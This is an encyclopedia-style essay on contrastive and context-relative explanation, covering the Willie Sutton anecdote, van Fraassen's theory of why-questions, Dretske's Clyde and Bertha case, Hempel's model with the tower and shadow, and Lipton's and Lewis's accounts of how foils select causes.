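# Contrastive and context-relative explanation in philosophy, social science and explainable AI

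## Why the same event can have different explanations

A contrastive explanation says why one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers began to study such explanations closely in the 1970s, after several noticed that a good answer to one "why" question can be a bad answer to another about the same event. The idea has since spread to social science and to explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining to people what AI systems do.

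The stock example is Willie Sutton, an American bank robber active from the 1920s. When asked why he robbed banks, he answered that banks were where the money was. The questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all, rather than earn an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, corner shops. His reply answers that second question well, but it doesn't explain why he became a robber, since honest people also know where the money is. Alan Garfinkel, a philosopher who wrote about explanation in social theory, introduced the story to philosophers in a version where a priest asks the question.

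The story is probably apocryphal, at least in that form. O'Toole (2013) collected the early printings in *I rob banks because that's where the money is*. The oldest is a *Saturday Evening Post* article of January 1951, in which an unnamed "someone" asks the question and the journalist imagines replies Sutton might have given, such as that a banker had foreclosed on the family home or a banker's daughter had turned him down. Sutton denied the remark in his 1976 memoir and credited it to a reporter who needed copy, a denial that Snopes accepts. But O'Toole also found a newspaper interview from March 1952 in which Sutton uses the words while describing how he went back to banks because stolen jewels had become hard to sell. If the interviewer reported him correctly, Sutton was comparing banks with jewels and his listener knew it, so he was neither joking nor dodging the question. In the memoir,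 Sutton also answered the question people usually have in mind, writing that he robbed banks because he enjoyed it.

### Fact, foil and contrast class

The explanandum is the thing that needs explaining, here Sutton's robbing banks. The explanans is whatever someone offers to explain it, here the location of the money. In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, an alternative that did not happen. Sutton and the priest agree on the fact, but the priest's foil is earning an honest living and Sutton's is robbing some other target.

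The fact and foils together form the contrast class, the set of alternatives among which the asker wants to know what made the difference. (Some writers include only the foils, but this matters little.) People seldom spell the class out. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen points out in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that they seldom need to, because everyone in the conversation already knows which alternatives are meant. Problems arise when people wrongly assume they have the same alternatives in mind.

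Van Fraassen's own example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The words stay the same, and the question changes with the stress:

- "Why did *Adam* eat the apple?" The asker wants to know why it was Adam and not somebody else. One might reply that Eve offered it to nobody else.
- "Why did Adam *eat* the apple?" The foil might be handing it back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer.
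- "Why did Adam eat the *apple*?" The foils are the other fruits in the garden. Hunger is now a bad answer, since a pear would have dealt with it equally well. In a later passage of the book, which also appears separately as *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen suggests a better one: an apple was what Eve offered him.

Stress only partly identifies the foil. A listener who hears the stress on "eat" can tell that the foil is something else Adam might have done, but not whether it is giving the apple back or throwing it away. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, proposes that when no word is stressed, we can always use the bare opposite as the foil and ask why Adam ate the apple rather than not eating it.

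Van Fraassen traced the point about why-questions to unpublished work that Bengt Hansson circulated in 1974. Fred Dretske had published a closely related argument in 1972, in a paper called *Contrastive Statements*. It concerned what linguists call focus, which Glanzberg (2003), in *Focus*, describes as a kind of prominence within a sentence, usually marked by stress on a word. Focus does not affect whether a simple sentence is true. "Clyde married Bertha" has the same truth value whichever word the speaker stresses, and Dretske agreed that the variants have the same meaning. But he claimed that they can change the meaning of a larger sentence that contains them, for example when they follow "because" or "the reason".

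The case he built for this, as Roche and Roche, in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus*, retell it, runs as follows. Clyde is a contented bachelor who will inherit a great deal of money provided he marries by the age of thirty. He finds Bertha, an archaeologist who spends eleven months of every year on digs abroad, and marries her. Now compare two statements:

- The reason Clyde *married* Bertha was to qualify for the inheritance.
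- The reason Clyde married *Bertha* was to qualify for the inheritance.

Dretske held that the statement is true when "married" is stressed and false when "Bertha" is stressed. Any wife would have secured the money, and Clyde picked Bertha because she would hardly ever be at home.

A loan works the same way. Suppose Clyde lends Alex $300 because he thinks Alex needs that much. This explains why he lent $300 rather than $500, but not why he lent the money rather than giving it. Dretske argued that such a reason explains only the part of the action that is in focus, while the rest is taken for granted.

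The examples are persuasive, but they depend on readers' intuitions about the wording, and a reader who finds the statement about Bertha misleading rather than false has not obviously made a mistake. In *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, Hitchcock found that one body of literature on stress in causal claims had followed Dretske's work and another on stress in explanations had followed van Fraassen's, and that the two had stayed almost entirely separate.

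### Foils that could also have happened

In "why did Ann win the race rather than Ben?", the contrast is incompatible because, barring a dead heat, the fact (Ann won) rules out the foil (Ben won). "Why did Ann fall ill rather than Ben?" has a compatible contrast, since both could have fallen ill and Ann's illness did not keep Ben well.

The example in the literature is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small share of them. The philosopher Peter Lipton used it to argue that someone who asks why the fact rather than the foil occurred need not think that the two exclude each other. We can sensibly ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, even though both could have. We can even ask such a question while falsely believing that only one of the two things could have happened. If someone asks why Jane rather than Frank won the philosophy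 prize, and then learns that the committee sometimes awards two, she will still want an answer.

Gijsbers thinks that this conflates two different things. In his view, the foils in a contrast class always exclude the fact, and the question about Smith and Jones is really two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than not getting it, and why Jones did not get it rather than getting it. His test is to count how many times the answer has to use its general rule. To explain why Jones rather than Smith won first prize in an essay competition, we apply "whoever writes the best essay wins" once, and that covers both the winner and the loser. To explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, we need the link between syphilis and paresis twice, once for Smith, who had untreated syphilis, and once for Jones, who did not.

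Whether or not these are two questions, the test shows a practical difference. If we assume that exactly one of two incompatible things would happen, explaining the fact also explains why the foil didn't happen, but this doesn't hold when the foil is compatible with the fact. An answer that mentions only Smith's medical history leaves out half of what the asker wanted, because Jones may have had the same history.

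### The model without an asker

Contrasts matter little in the older account of explanation that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948 as *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. On their model, an explanation is an argument whose premises, the explanans, are general laws and statements of particular conditions, and whose conclusion is a sentence describing the event. In *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) requires the conclusion to follow from the premises by valid inference, though for statistical laws the premises need only make it highly probable. An example from van Fraassen's book fits the pattern. If two kilograms of copper at 60°C are put into three kilograms of water at 20°C, both settle at 22.5°C. The specific heats of copper and water are 0.1 and 1, and energy is conserved, so the heat that the copper loses equals the heat that the water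 gains. If T is the final temperature, then 0.1 × 2 × (60 − T) = 1 × 3 × (T − 20), which gives T = 22.5.

On this model, an argument is an explanation if its premises are true and its conclusion follows, whoever asked for it and whatever puzzled them. Much of the model's appeal was that it made explanation as objective as proof. But the calculation only explains why the copper and water settle at 22.5°C rather than at 30°C. It doesn't explain why they reach a common temperature at all, because the equation has the same T on both sides and so assumes that they do. A defender of the model can fairly reply that this second question has a different explanandum, for which there is a different argument. A large part of the later debate is about how far that reply can be extended.

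### Three claims about context

In this debate, context means the situation in which someone asks for an explanation: who they are, what they already know and what they want the answer for. "Explanation depends on context" can mean at least three things, which people often confuse. Sutton's reply to the priest shows the difference. We might say that Sutton answered a question the priest had not asked, that he named a real cause of the robberies but not one the priest had any use for, or that he gave the priest no explanation at all.

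The least controversial of these ideas is that context determines which question someone is asking, which is consistent with Hempel's model. Many ordinary sentences depend on context in a similar way. Whether "I am happy now" is true depends on who says it and when, but once we know the speaker and the time, its truth is a matter of fact. Perhaps why-questions work the same way, and the facts determine the answer once the foil is specified.

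Another claim is that context decides which of many true answers is worth giving. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which several people explain the same road death. A physician blames haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defective brake block and a town planner tall shrubs at the turning. All of them may be right. On van Fraassen's account, the planner treats the state of the brakes as given and asks what would have happened without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. Because one cannot hold a thing fixed and vary it at the same time, he thought it too simple to say that each person picks the part of one long causal story that bears on their job.

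The strongest claim is that context decides whether an answer is true, or whether it is an explanation at all. In the chapter *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), Hitchcock returns to the example of Adam. "Adam ate the apple because he was hungry" sounds true if the foil is giving it back to Eve, and false if the foil is eating the pear. Hitchcock writes that many authors have claimed that the truth "or at least the felicity" of explanations is sensitive to contrast. A felicitous remark is an apt one, and a remark can be true without being apt. If hunger is merely an inapt thing to mention when the foil is eating the pear, the example supports only the weaker claim that context decides which answers are worth giving.

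Even if the sentence is false when the pear is the foil, that falls short of the strongest claim, because the sentence may simply be incomplete. If we add each foil, we get two different statements, one true and one false, and neither changes its truth value depending on who is listening. Dretske's verdicts on Clyde and Bertha can be read in the same way. To show something stronger, we would need a case in which the question is complete, including its foil, and the same true reply explains the event for one asker but not for another.

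Van Fraassen believes that there are such cases, because he thinks context also determines what kind of connection, such as a cause or a function, the asker wants. Philosophers who are more realist about causes reply that an event has the same causes whoever asks, and that a contrast only helps us select among them. Others doubt that contrasts are needed, and try to break "why P rather than Q?" down into plain questions about P and Q.

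## The view that context settles what counts as an explanation

Van Fraassen's theory begins with the claim that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. He compares an explanation to a daughter: a woman is a daughter only in relation to a parent, and ordinary information is an explanation only in relation to a question that somebody asks. Earlier philosophers had treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, and he adds context as a third term. He argues in *The Scientific Image* that even an omniscient being would not have one complete explanation of an event. If it had no particular interests, it would never ask why, and if it had some, its questions would depend on context as much as ours do.

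### What a why-question contains

On this theory, a why-question consists of three things, written ⟨P_k, X, R⟩. P_k is the fact, called the topic, and X is the contrast class. R is the relevance relation, the kind of connection an answer must have to the topic and its alternatives. A statement A is relevant to the question exactly when R holds between A and the pair ⟨P_k, X⟩.

Suppose someone at a power station asks, "Why is this conductor warped?" The contrast class might contain other conductors (why this one rather than that one?) or other shapes (why warped rather than straight?). Even if we know which contrast she means, we still don't know what kind of reason she wants. If she wants the events that led up to the warping, we might mention a human error or moisture in a switch. If she already knows about those, she may want the standing conditions that allowed those events to warp the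 conductor, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. She may even think, perhaps wrongly, that the warping has a function in running the station.

Van Fraassen adapts another example from Aristotle. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This is impudent if the father wanted to hear something like "because we're expecting company". But if the two of them are rewiring the house, and the father fears that a short circuit has bypassed the switch, it is just what he needs to know. (Some philosophers of language doubt that "why" contains any hidden element like R.)

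A direct answer has the form "P_k in contrast to the rest of X because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that the topic P_k is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true and that A is relevant. Van Fraassen calls A the core of the answer, since in practice people just say "because A".

Van Fraassen departs from most other philosophers in his claim about relevance. He thinks "because" signals only that A bears the relevance relation R to the topic and its contrast class, not that A brought the topic about or that the topic would not have been true without A. Suppose you ask him why he got up at seven. If you want the events that led to it, he can answer "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If you want his motive, he has to say that he had none and got up from force of habit. The milkman woke him in both cases, but "because" fits only in the first.

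The question itself presupposes three things:

- The topic is true.
- No other member of the contrast class is true.
- At least one relevant statement is true.

Whether the question arises in a conversation depends on K, the theories and information that the participants accept. K must imply the first two presuppositions and must not imply that the third is false. K need not contain the answer, because if it had to, people could only ask about things they already understood.

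This view explains why it is sometimes right to refuse a why-question. If a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis, we can tell her that he had untreated syphilis. If she asks why he has it, of all the members of his country club, and they all had untreated syphilis too, there is no answer. Physics can likewise explain why a uranium atom decayed, but not why it decayed at this moment rather than another.

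### How to judge an answer

A relevant answer can still be a bad one, so van Fraassen proposes three tests for evaluating answers, though he is less confident in them than in the rest of his theory. One test is whether A is credible. If K implies that A is false, we discard the answer. Otherwise, we ask how probable K makes A.

Another test is whether A favours the topic over its alternatives. We can't use all of K for this, because K already includes the topic, so the topic has a probability of 1 with or without A. We use only a part of K, which he calls K(Q), containing general theory and some further facts but nothing that implies the topic. He admits that he can say little about how context selects this part. If A and K(Q) together imply the topic and rule out the alternatives, A gets top marks. If they don't, A should at least make the topic stand out from the alternatives.

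An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. Suppose there are a thousand alternatives. Ten of them, including the topic, have a probability of 0.099 each, and the others have almost none. Answer A then lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, so that each gets about 0.0009. (The printed text has a smaller figure here, but then the probabilities would not sum to one.) The topic is now slightly less likely, but it is far more likely than any alternative, whereas before nine others were equally likely. By contrast, "it was sprayed with defoliant" is a bad answer to "why is this plant alive?", because it does not favour the plant's being alive.

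Finally, we compare A with other answers to the same question, which might be more probable, favour the topic more, or make A irrelevant. In one example, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments that reject more people. If we ask why it rejected Janet, "because she is a woman" seems to favour the topic. But once we know that she applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to the probability that she was rejected, so "because she applied to history" is the better answer.

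### The tower and the shadow

Hempel's model has a well-known problem with the direction of explanation. If a tower is 175 feet high and the sun is 30° above the horizon, the shadow on level ground is 175 / tan 30°, or about 303 feet long. This derivation explains the length of the shadow. But we can also start with the shadow and calculate that the tower is 303 × tan 30°, or about 175 feet high, and few people would say that this explains the tower's height. The premises are true in both cases and the laws are the same, so both derivations qualify as explanations under the model.

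Van Fraassen thinks the asymmetry between towers and shadows comes from the relevance relation, R. When we ask about them, we usually want to know how something came about. The tower's height explains how the shadow came to be so long, but the shadow's length doesn't explain how the tower came to be so high. If this asymmetry depends on context, then in some other context the shadow's length should explain the tower's height. In *The Scientific Image*, he calls this a crucial test of his account, and he wrote a short story to show that the account passes.

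The narrator is having tea with a friend of his father's, an elderly French Chevalier, on the Chevalier's terrace. As the shadow of a tower creeps towards them, the narrator asks why it has to be so long. The Chevalier replies that he built the tower in 1930 on the spot where an ancestor of his had greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year, and the length of the shadow follows from the height, the course of the sun and the laws of light. That night a housemaid, who afterwards disappears through the wall, gives the narrator a different explanation. She says that the tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he was madly in love with, and that it had to be so high because he had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love.

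In the Chevalier's version, the height of the tower explains the shadow, while in the housemaid's, the shadow seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, accept that the housemaid has given an explanation but deny that it reverses the direction of explanation. Her premises are that the Chevalier wanted a shadow that would reach the terrace, knew how high a tower had to be to cast one, and built accordingly. They don't include the shadow's actual length, and her explanation runs from causes to effects as usual. Van Fraassen partly concedes this when he introduces the story as one in which a person's desires become the relevant kind of cause.

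Another weakness of the story is that it changes more than the context. The Chevalier and the housemaid disagree about why the tower is 175 feet high, and at most one of them is right, so the facts aren't held fixed as the test requires.

### If anything can be relevant

Kitcher and Salmon's main objection is that the formal theory puts no limits on R. The full argument, which also appears in Salmon's *Causality and Explanation*, uses the fact that logicians treat a relation as a set of pairs, so we can make one up by listing what it connects. This lets us make any truth a direct answer to the question of why any other truth holds. For example, the topic could be the truth that Adam ate the apple, and the contrast class could also contain the falsehood that he ate the pear. We can define R so that it connects the truth that Paris is the capital of France to this topic and class. All three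 presuppositions then hold, so "because Paris is the capital of France" is a direct answer to why Adam ate the apple, and it is the only one if R connects no other truth to them.

We might hope that the three tests would catch this, since the statement about Paris doesn't favour apples over pears. But Kitcher and Salmon have a second construction that gets past the tests. This time R holds whenever the answer logically implies the topic. If A is the statement about Paris, the answer is:

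*A; and if A, then P_k; and no other member of X is true.*

In logic, an "if … then" statement of this kind is true whenever its second half is true. So anyone who accepts that Paris is the capital, and that Adam ate the apple and not the pear, has to accept the whole answer, which makes it as credible as an answer can be. It also implies the topic and rules out the alternatives, so it favours the topic as strongly as possible, and no rival answer can do better. The claim about Paris, A, is essential to the answer because the topic no longer follows without it. The answer obviously assumes the fact it is supposed to explain, but van Fraassen guards against this only in the background knowledge K(Q), not in the answer itself.

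Their less artificial example is the astrological question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, rather than on some other day that year or not that year at all. R is astral influence, which links the positions of the stars and planets at someone's birth to that person's fate, and the answer is a true description of the sky when Kennedy was born. Kitcher and Salmon think that anyone who accepts twentieth-century science should reject the question, but they see nothing in van Fraassen's conditions that excludes it.

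Later writers sometimes make the example sound more damaging than it is. In *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, Wayne applies it to the warped conductor and concludes that on van Fraassen's theory astrology explains the warping too. In the original example, the astrological answer is credible because astronomers agree on where the planets were. But it fails the test of favouring, since the planets' positions do not change the probability that Kennedy would die on a particular day. Kitcher and Salmon say this themselves. The answer does well only if we use the personal probabilities of someone who believes in astrology, or add an "if … then" clause like the one about Paris. Without such an addition, the example shows that astrological replies count as answers on the theory, but not that they count as good ones.

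### Attempts to restrict relevance

The obvious solution is to allow only genuine relevance relations. Van Fraassen already writes in *The Scientific Image* that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, argue from this sentence that Kitcher and Salmon misread the theory, a point they credit to Alan Richardson. On their reading, accepted science limits what can be relevant, and the asker's interests select from what remains. Van Fraassen would therefore reject the question about Kennedy's stars, however his tests would score the answer. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context.

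But van Fraassen isn't consistent about this. When he introduces R with the example of the conductor, he says that if someone asks for the events leading up to the warping, even witches' spells count as relevant, because we evaluate the answers later. His formal definitions don't repeat the restriction either. Lloyd and Anderson's reading fits his general view of science, but it requires adding to the definitions.

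This addition solves the problem for astrology and Paris, but not for the shadow. Accepted optics connects the height of the tower and the length of the shadow in both directions. Kitcher and Salmon let R be derivability in Hempel's style, without any psychological premises, which makes the length of the shadow a perfect answer to why the tower is so high. They make the same point with an old example of Hempel's, in which Horace is bald because he belongs to the Greenbury school board and all its members are bald. Neither answer relies on bad science. To exclude them, we need to say which respectable connections explain a fact and which only let us infer it. Hempel's model already had this problem, and Lloyd and Anderson's reply doesn't solve it.

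Requiring that A change the probabilities of the alternatives would not exclude the trick answers, because they change them too. Kitcher and Salmon think that the probabilities must at least reflect something objective, such as frequencies, rather than one person's beliefs. This would rule out the example of the believer in astrology but not the shadow example, because the correlation between tall towers and long shadows holds equally well in both directions. In conversation, van Fraassen told them that he saw the need to separate genuine relevance relations from the rest and thought Aristotle's four types of cause were a promising start.

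Such a list of relevance relations might be the same for every science and period, or it might change. Aristotle's physics, unlike Newton's, explained things by their purposes. Someone who thinks relevance varies will say that purposes once explained motion but no longer do, while someone who thinks it is fixed will say that they never did. Kitcher and Salmon leave this open, since either way we would have to say what belongs on the list.

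A restriction also creates a problem for van Fraassen in particular. He believes that science aims only at theories that fit everything observable, and that explanatory power gives us a reason to use a theory but no extra reason to believe it. If some relevance relations are objectively genuine, two theories could fit the observations equally well while only one of them explained anything. Kitcher and Salmon think he must either let anything explain anything or admit that theories have an objective merit besides fitting the observations. They claim only that the second option is a first step towards believing what theories say about unobservable things, not that it forces him to believe it.

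Lloyd and Anderson respond that van Fraassen's account needs no more objectivity than accepted science provides. Salmon had suggested adding to the account the philosopher Peter Railton's idea of an "ideal explanatory text", which contains everything relevant to an event. Everyday explanations give us parts of this text. Lloyd and Anderson point out that we can find out what the text contains only by consulting the science we have.

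They imagine that Jane accepts a medical theory on which smoking is relevant to lung cancer, and that Dick does not. If someone asks which smoking history explains a patient's cancer, Dick can't reject the question on the basis of what his tarot reader told him, but he could if he had good reason to hold a rival scientific theory. On this version, context still matters, but what counts as an explanation depends mostly on the state of the science rather than on the asker's interests.

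### Stating the contrast in full

Since R causes so much trouble, perhaps we can do without it. Christopher Pincock argues in *Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation* that a fully stated contrast leaves no work for a relevance relation set by context. This position is a form of invariantism, on which what explains what does not vary with context. (Causal accounts of contrast reach a similar conclusion from the causes themselves.)

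The porch light example fits this view well. The father rewiring the house wants to know why current is reaching the bulb through the switch rather than around it. The father wondering about visitors wants to know why somebody turned the light on rather than leaving it off. Once we state these different contrasts, we don't need R to determine which answer is appropriate.

Another of van Fraassen's examples, the question of why the blood circulates, is harder. One answer is that the heart pumps it, and another is that it brings oxygen to every part of the body. Both answers seem to have the same foil, that the blood doesn't circulate. An invariantist could say that the first answer compares this body with one whose heart has stopped, and the second compares animals that have a circulation with animals that lack one. This may be right, but if our only reason to distinguish these foils is that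 we already know which kind of answer we want, then the choice of contrast still depends on R.

### The aims of a discipline

Wayne thinks that context can matter even after we have fully specified the question. The relevant context is a scientific community's aims besides explanation, such as prediction, intervention or understanding. Two communities that share a theory may rank these aims differently, and so may legitimately have different standards for what counts as an explanation. He calls this view constrained contextualism.

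One of Wayne's cases is Archimedes' principle, which says that the upward force on an object in a fluid equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. The philosopher Marc Lange holds that this weight can explain the force because it appears as a single quantity when we derive the principle from the conservation of energy. In hydrodynamics, the weight is just density times gravity times volume. Wayne finds it odd that an explanation in hydrodynamics should depend on a derivation from somewhere else. He thinks the principle explains in hydrodynamics because people can use it to work out what would happen if they intervened. For example, if the displaced water weighed twice as much, the force would double. But the force would double whether or not anyone in the field wanted to control anything, so the case doesn't show that the community's aims are what make the principle explanatory.

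Wayne's case about gravitational waves is better. Physicists have two ways to model the waves from a pair of black holes or neutron stars that spiral into each other. The older one approximates Einstein's equations separately near the pair and far away, then matches the results at the boundary. The newer one, from 2006, borrows methods from quantum field theory. It treats the bodies as point particles and gives them quantum-like properties that are impossible in general relativity, but it reproduced in months results that had taken years, and it now predicts more. Wayne used to think that only the older models explain the waves. He now thinks the newer ones can too, because they use techniques that physicists apply to many other systems, and so give the kind of understanding that this community wants. Both groups of physicists use the same theory to explain the same waves, so something else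 must account for their different standards. A critic could still say that the newer models give understanding without explaining, and Wayne says we can't simply take the physicists' word that the models explain.

To avoid the conclusion that anything goes, he sets three conditions:

- Only established scientific aims count, so a need for funding or public support doesn't.
- An explanation must be consistent with the mathematics and the empirical content of the relevant theory.
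- The content of the explanation must actually serve the aim, whatever the community claims.

It isn't obvious that the newer wave models meet the second condition, given that they assume things the theory rules out.

Angela Potochnik, who works on idealisation in science, argues that the aims of science usually conflict. A model that isolates one important cause may explain well but predict badly because it leaves out so much. Wayne replies that whether the aims conflict is an empirical question and that the same causal knowledge often serves both explanation and prediction, but he limits his view to cases in which the aims align. He also says he has not yet developed this view into a full account of explanation.

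The tower is also a problem for Wayne. Surveyors want to predict heights, and a height calculated from a shadow serves that aim, fits accepted optics and does so through its content. The three conditions therefore allow the shadow to explain the tower's height. Wayne also requires explanations to meet the standards of philosophical accounts, so one of those accounts would have to rule this out.

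## The view that contrasts select among real causes

A farmer in India may blame a famine there on drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, borrows this example from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. He thinks both people may be right, because they have different foils in mind. The farmer wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years. If the stores were just as empty in those years, the drought explains the difference and the empty stores don't. The official wants to know why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries. If some of those countries had the same drought but plenty of stored food, the empty stores explain the difference and the drought doesn't.

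On this view, the asker's interests determine the foil, and the causal facts determine which answer is correct. This leaves less to context than van Fraassen's theory does. The farmer can ask about other years, but he doesn't decide whether the drought made the difference. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, says that people who want an explanation have complete control over the question but none over whether an answer is adequate, so an inadequate answer can satisfy them.

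The view also implies that the tower's shadow cannot explain why the tower is 175 feet high, whatever the foil, because the shadow does not cause that height. Lipton's earlier paper *Contrastive Explanation* makes the same point about stars. The speed at which a star moves away from us explains the red shift in its light. The red shift may be essential evidence for the speed, but doesn't explain it.

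Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causal history of a car crash might include a bald tyre, an icy road, a drunk driver, a blind corner and the upbringing that made the driver reckless. People who call different items on this list "the cause" agree about the history and disagree only about which part matters for their purposes. The history also includes the birth of the driver's grandmother, which hardly anyone would mention. Lewis sees no need to settle whether unsatisfying information about the causal history is a bad explanation or no explanation at all.

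### Three accounts of how a foil selects a cause

Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argues that "why P rather than Q?" should be equivalent to a plain question about a proposition. Lipton draws on this for what he calls the exclusion account, in which we explain P as if nobody had mentioned Q and then add that Q could not have happened because P did.

Lewis gave the foil a larger role. He thought that to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, if Q had happened. His example was why he went to Monash University, in Australia, in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. He also wanted to be somewhere he had good friends, but he had good friends in both places. That wish would have been a cause of his going to Oxford too, so it doesn't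 explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

On Lipton's own difference account, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. His 1990 version, the difference condition, requires an explanation to name something that caused P and to point out that nothing corresponding to it occurred in the history of not-Q. It refers to not-Q because Q never happened. Computer scientists have since formalized the condition.

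The table gives the verdict of each account on whether the cause explains the contrast. "Wrong" marks the verdicts that Lipton's examples count against.

| Cause and contrast | Circumstances | Exclusion | Lewis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's syphilis: why Smith rather than Jones got paresis | Jones had no syphilis | no (wrong) | yes | yes |
| | Jones had it too | no | yes (wrong) | no |
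| Monash's invitation: why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford | Oxford sent none | yes | yes | yes |
| | Oxford sent one too | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) | no |
| Johnson's steroids: why Johnson rather than Christie won the race | Christie took none | yes | yes | yes |
| | Christie took them too | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) | no |

The exclusion account fails in the paresis case because Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. In the race case, it counts too many causes as explanatory. Only one runner could win, so anything that explains Johnson's victory also explains why he beat each of the others. If steroids explain why he won, they explain why he beat Christie, even if Christie took the same drug. Changing the foil therefore never changes which causes are explanatory, although foils were introduced to make that difference.

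Lewis's account does better when the two cases share a single cause. Suppose the race took place at high altitude, which suits Johnson and Williams but not Christie. The altitude would have been a cause of a win by Williams but not of a win by Christie, so it explains why Johnson beat Christie but not why he beat Williams. The account fails when each case has its own cause of the same kind. Smith's syphilis could not have given Jones paresis, whether or not Jones had syphilis, so it always meets Lewis's requirement. Similarly, Monash's invitation could not have taken Lewis to Oxford, and the drugs in Johnson's blood could not have helped Christie.

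Lipton considers a repair that uses kinds of cause instead of particular causes. We would ask whether any invitation would have been a cause of Lewis's going to Oxford. This gives the right result when both universities invite him, but it makes the account too strict. Suppose Lewis goes only where people invite him. If he had gone to Oxford, an invitation would have been a cause, even though Oxford did not send one. The repaired account therefore implies that Monash's invitation does not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, even when only Monash invited him.

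The difference account gives the right answer in all six cases because it requires a comparison with what actually happened in the contrasting case. But Lipton chose these examples to show the flaws in rival accounts, and the difference account fits the altitude example less well. Both men ran at the same altitude, so we have to redescribe the cause as Johnson's ability to run well there, which Christie lacked.

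### Jones as a stand-in for Smith

The difference account resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century rule for discovering causes. We compare two cases that share every possible cause but one. If the effect occurs only where that one is present, we infer that it is a cause. For example, if Smith has paresis and Jones does not, and the only relevant difference between their medical histories is that Smith had syphilis, we can conclude that syphilis is a cause of paresis. Mill reasons from effects to causes, while an explanation uses a cause to account for an effect, but both rely on the same comparison.

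Lipton thinks that in both activities the second instance is only a substitute. Ideally, we would compare Smith with himself in a world much like ours where he never got paresis. We can't observe that world, so we look at Jones instead. Similarly, someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones got paresis often just wants to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well.

Lipton's reason for mentioning Jones is that the question about Smith alone is too vague. It asks how the past would have been different if the present had been different, which philosophers call a backward counterfactual. We can be confident that a match would not have lit if nobody had struck it, but it's hard to say whether somebody would still have struck it if it had not lit.

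A foil can reduce this vagueness by narrowing the alternative. "If Johnson had lost to Christie" leaves fewer possibilities open than "if Johnson had lost". A foil can also hold part of the past fixed. When we compare India with countries that had the same drought, we keep the drought and ask what else would have had to be different for India to avoid a famine. When we compare Smith with Jones, we hold fixed everything their pasts have in common, including things we don't know about. This also gives the right result when both universities invite Lewis. We hold Monash's invitation fixed because Oxford sent one too, so Monash's invitation can't be what made the difference.

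Lewis generally rejected backward counterfactuals, holding that if the present had been different, the past would normally have been the same and a small miracle would have broken the actual laws of nature. Lipton finds it incredible that the laws would have been different if you had not read his article. He also thinks that Lewis's own account of contrast requires the past to change. If Lewis had gone to Oxford to be with friends, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets. If he had instead prepared for Monash exactly as he did, until a last-minute miracle put him in Oxford, we would have no reason to say that his wish to see friends was a cause of his being there and Monash's invitation was not.

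Lipton's proposal also explains why a foil can help someone who already has a complete explanation. He imagines a car that belches black smoke, and a God who gives its owner a full Hempel-style deduction of why. Many of the causes in the deduction also make the car run normally, so an owner who removed one of them might stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to identify the part that needs repair.

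Some contrastive questions are about both sides. An employee who asks why her colleague got a promotion and she didn't probably wants to know about both of them. Lipton allows for such cases, since he says only that our interest is often in one side. Ylikoski goes further and treats every compatible foil as a stand-in for an incompatible one. On his analysis, we are asking why Smith has paresis rather than being like Jones, who doesn't have it. If the asker also wants to know about Jones, Ylikoski counts that as a separate question, much as Gijsbers does.

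### What counts as a counterpart

Lipton admits that the difference account is too simple. One problem is that it doesn't specify which absences count. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but this doesn't help to explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. We usually know which missing event is relevant, but Lipton would like a principle for identifying it. He wonders whether it must be an event that would have been a cause of the foil, if the foil had happened. An invitation from Oxford would pass this test, unlike one from Cambridge. But the test depends on a backward counterfactual, so some of the vagueness would return.

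Some pairs have no counterparts because they don't form a sensible contrast. Ylikoski discusses Elliott Sober's example of asking why the composer Kodály was Hungarian rather than a vegetarian. Sober proposed that in a sensible contrast, the fact and the absence of the foil must have a common cause, which makes the fact more likely than the foil. Eric Barnes objected that some pairs meet this condition and still don't form a sensible contrast. Ylikoski illustrates the objection with Tarja Halonen, who won the Finnish presidential election in 2000. Her victory and her not being depressed soon afterwards may well have had a common cause, but it is odd to ask why she won rather than being depressed.

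Lipton requires the two histories to be largely similar, which doesn't clearly exclude Halonen's case either. Barnes requires the fact and foil to belong to the same natural type of causal process, which rules out contrasting an election with a mood. Ylikoski thinks this is true but hardly clearer than Lipton's requirement, because Barnes doesn't say what makes two processes the same type.

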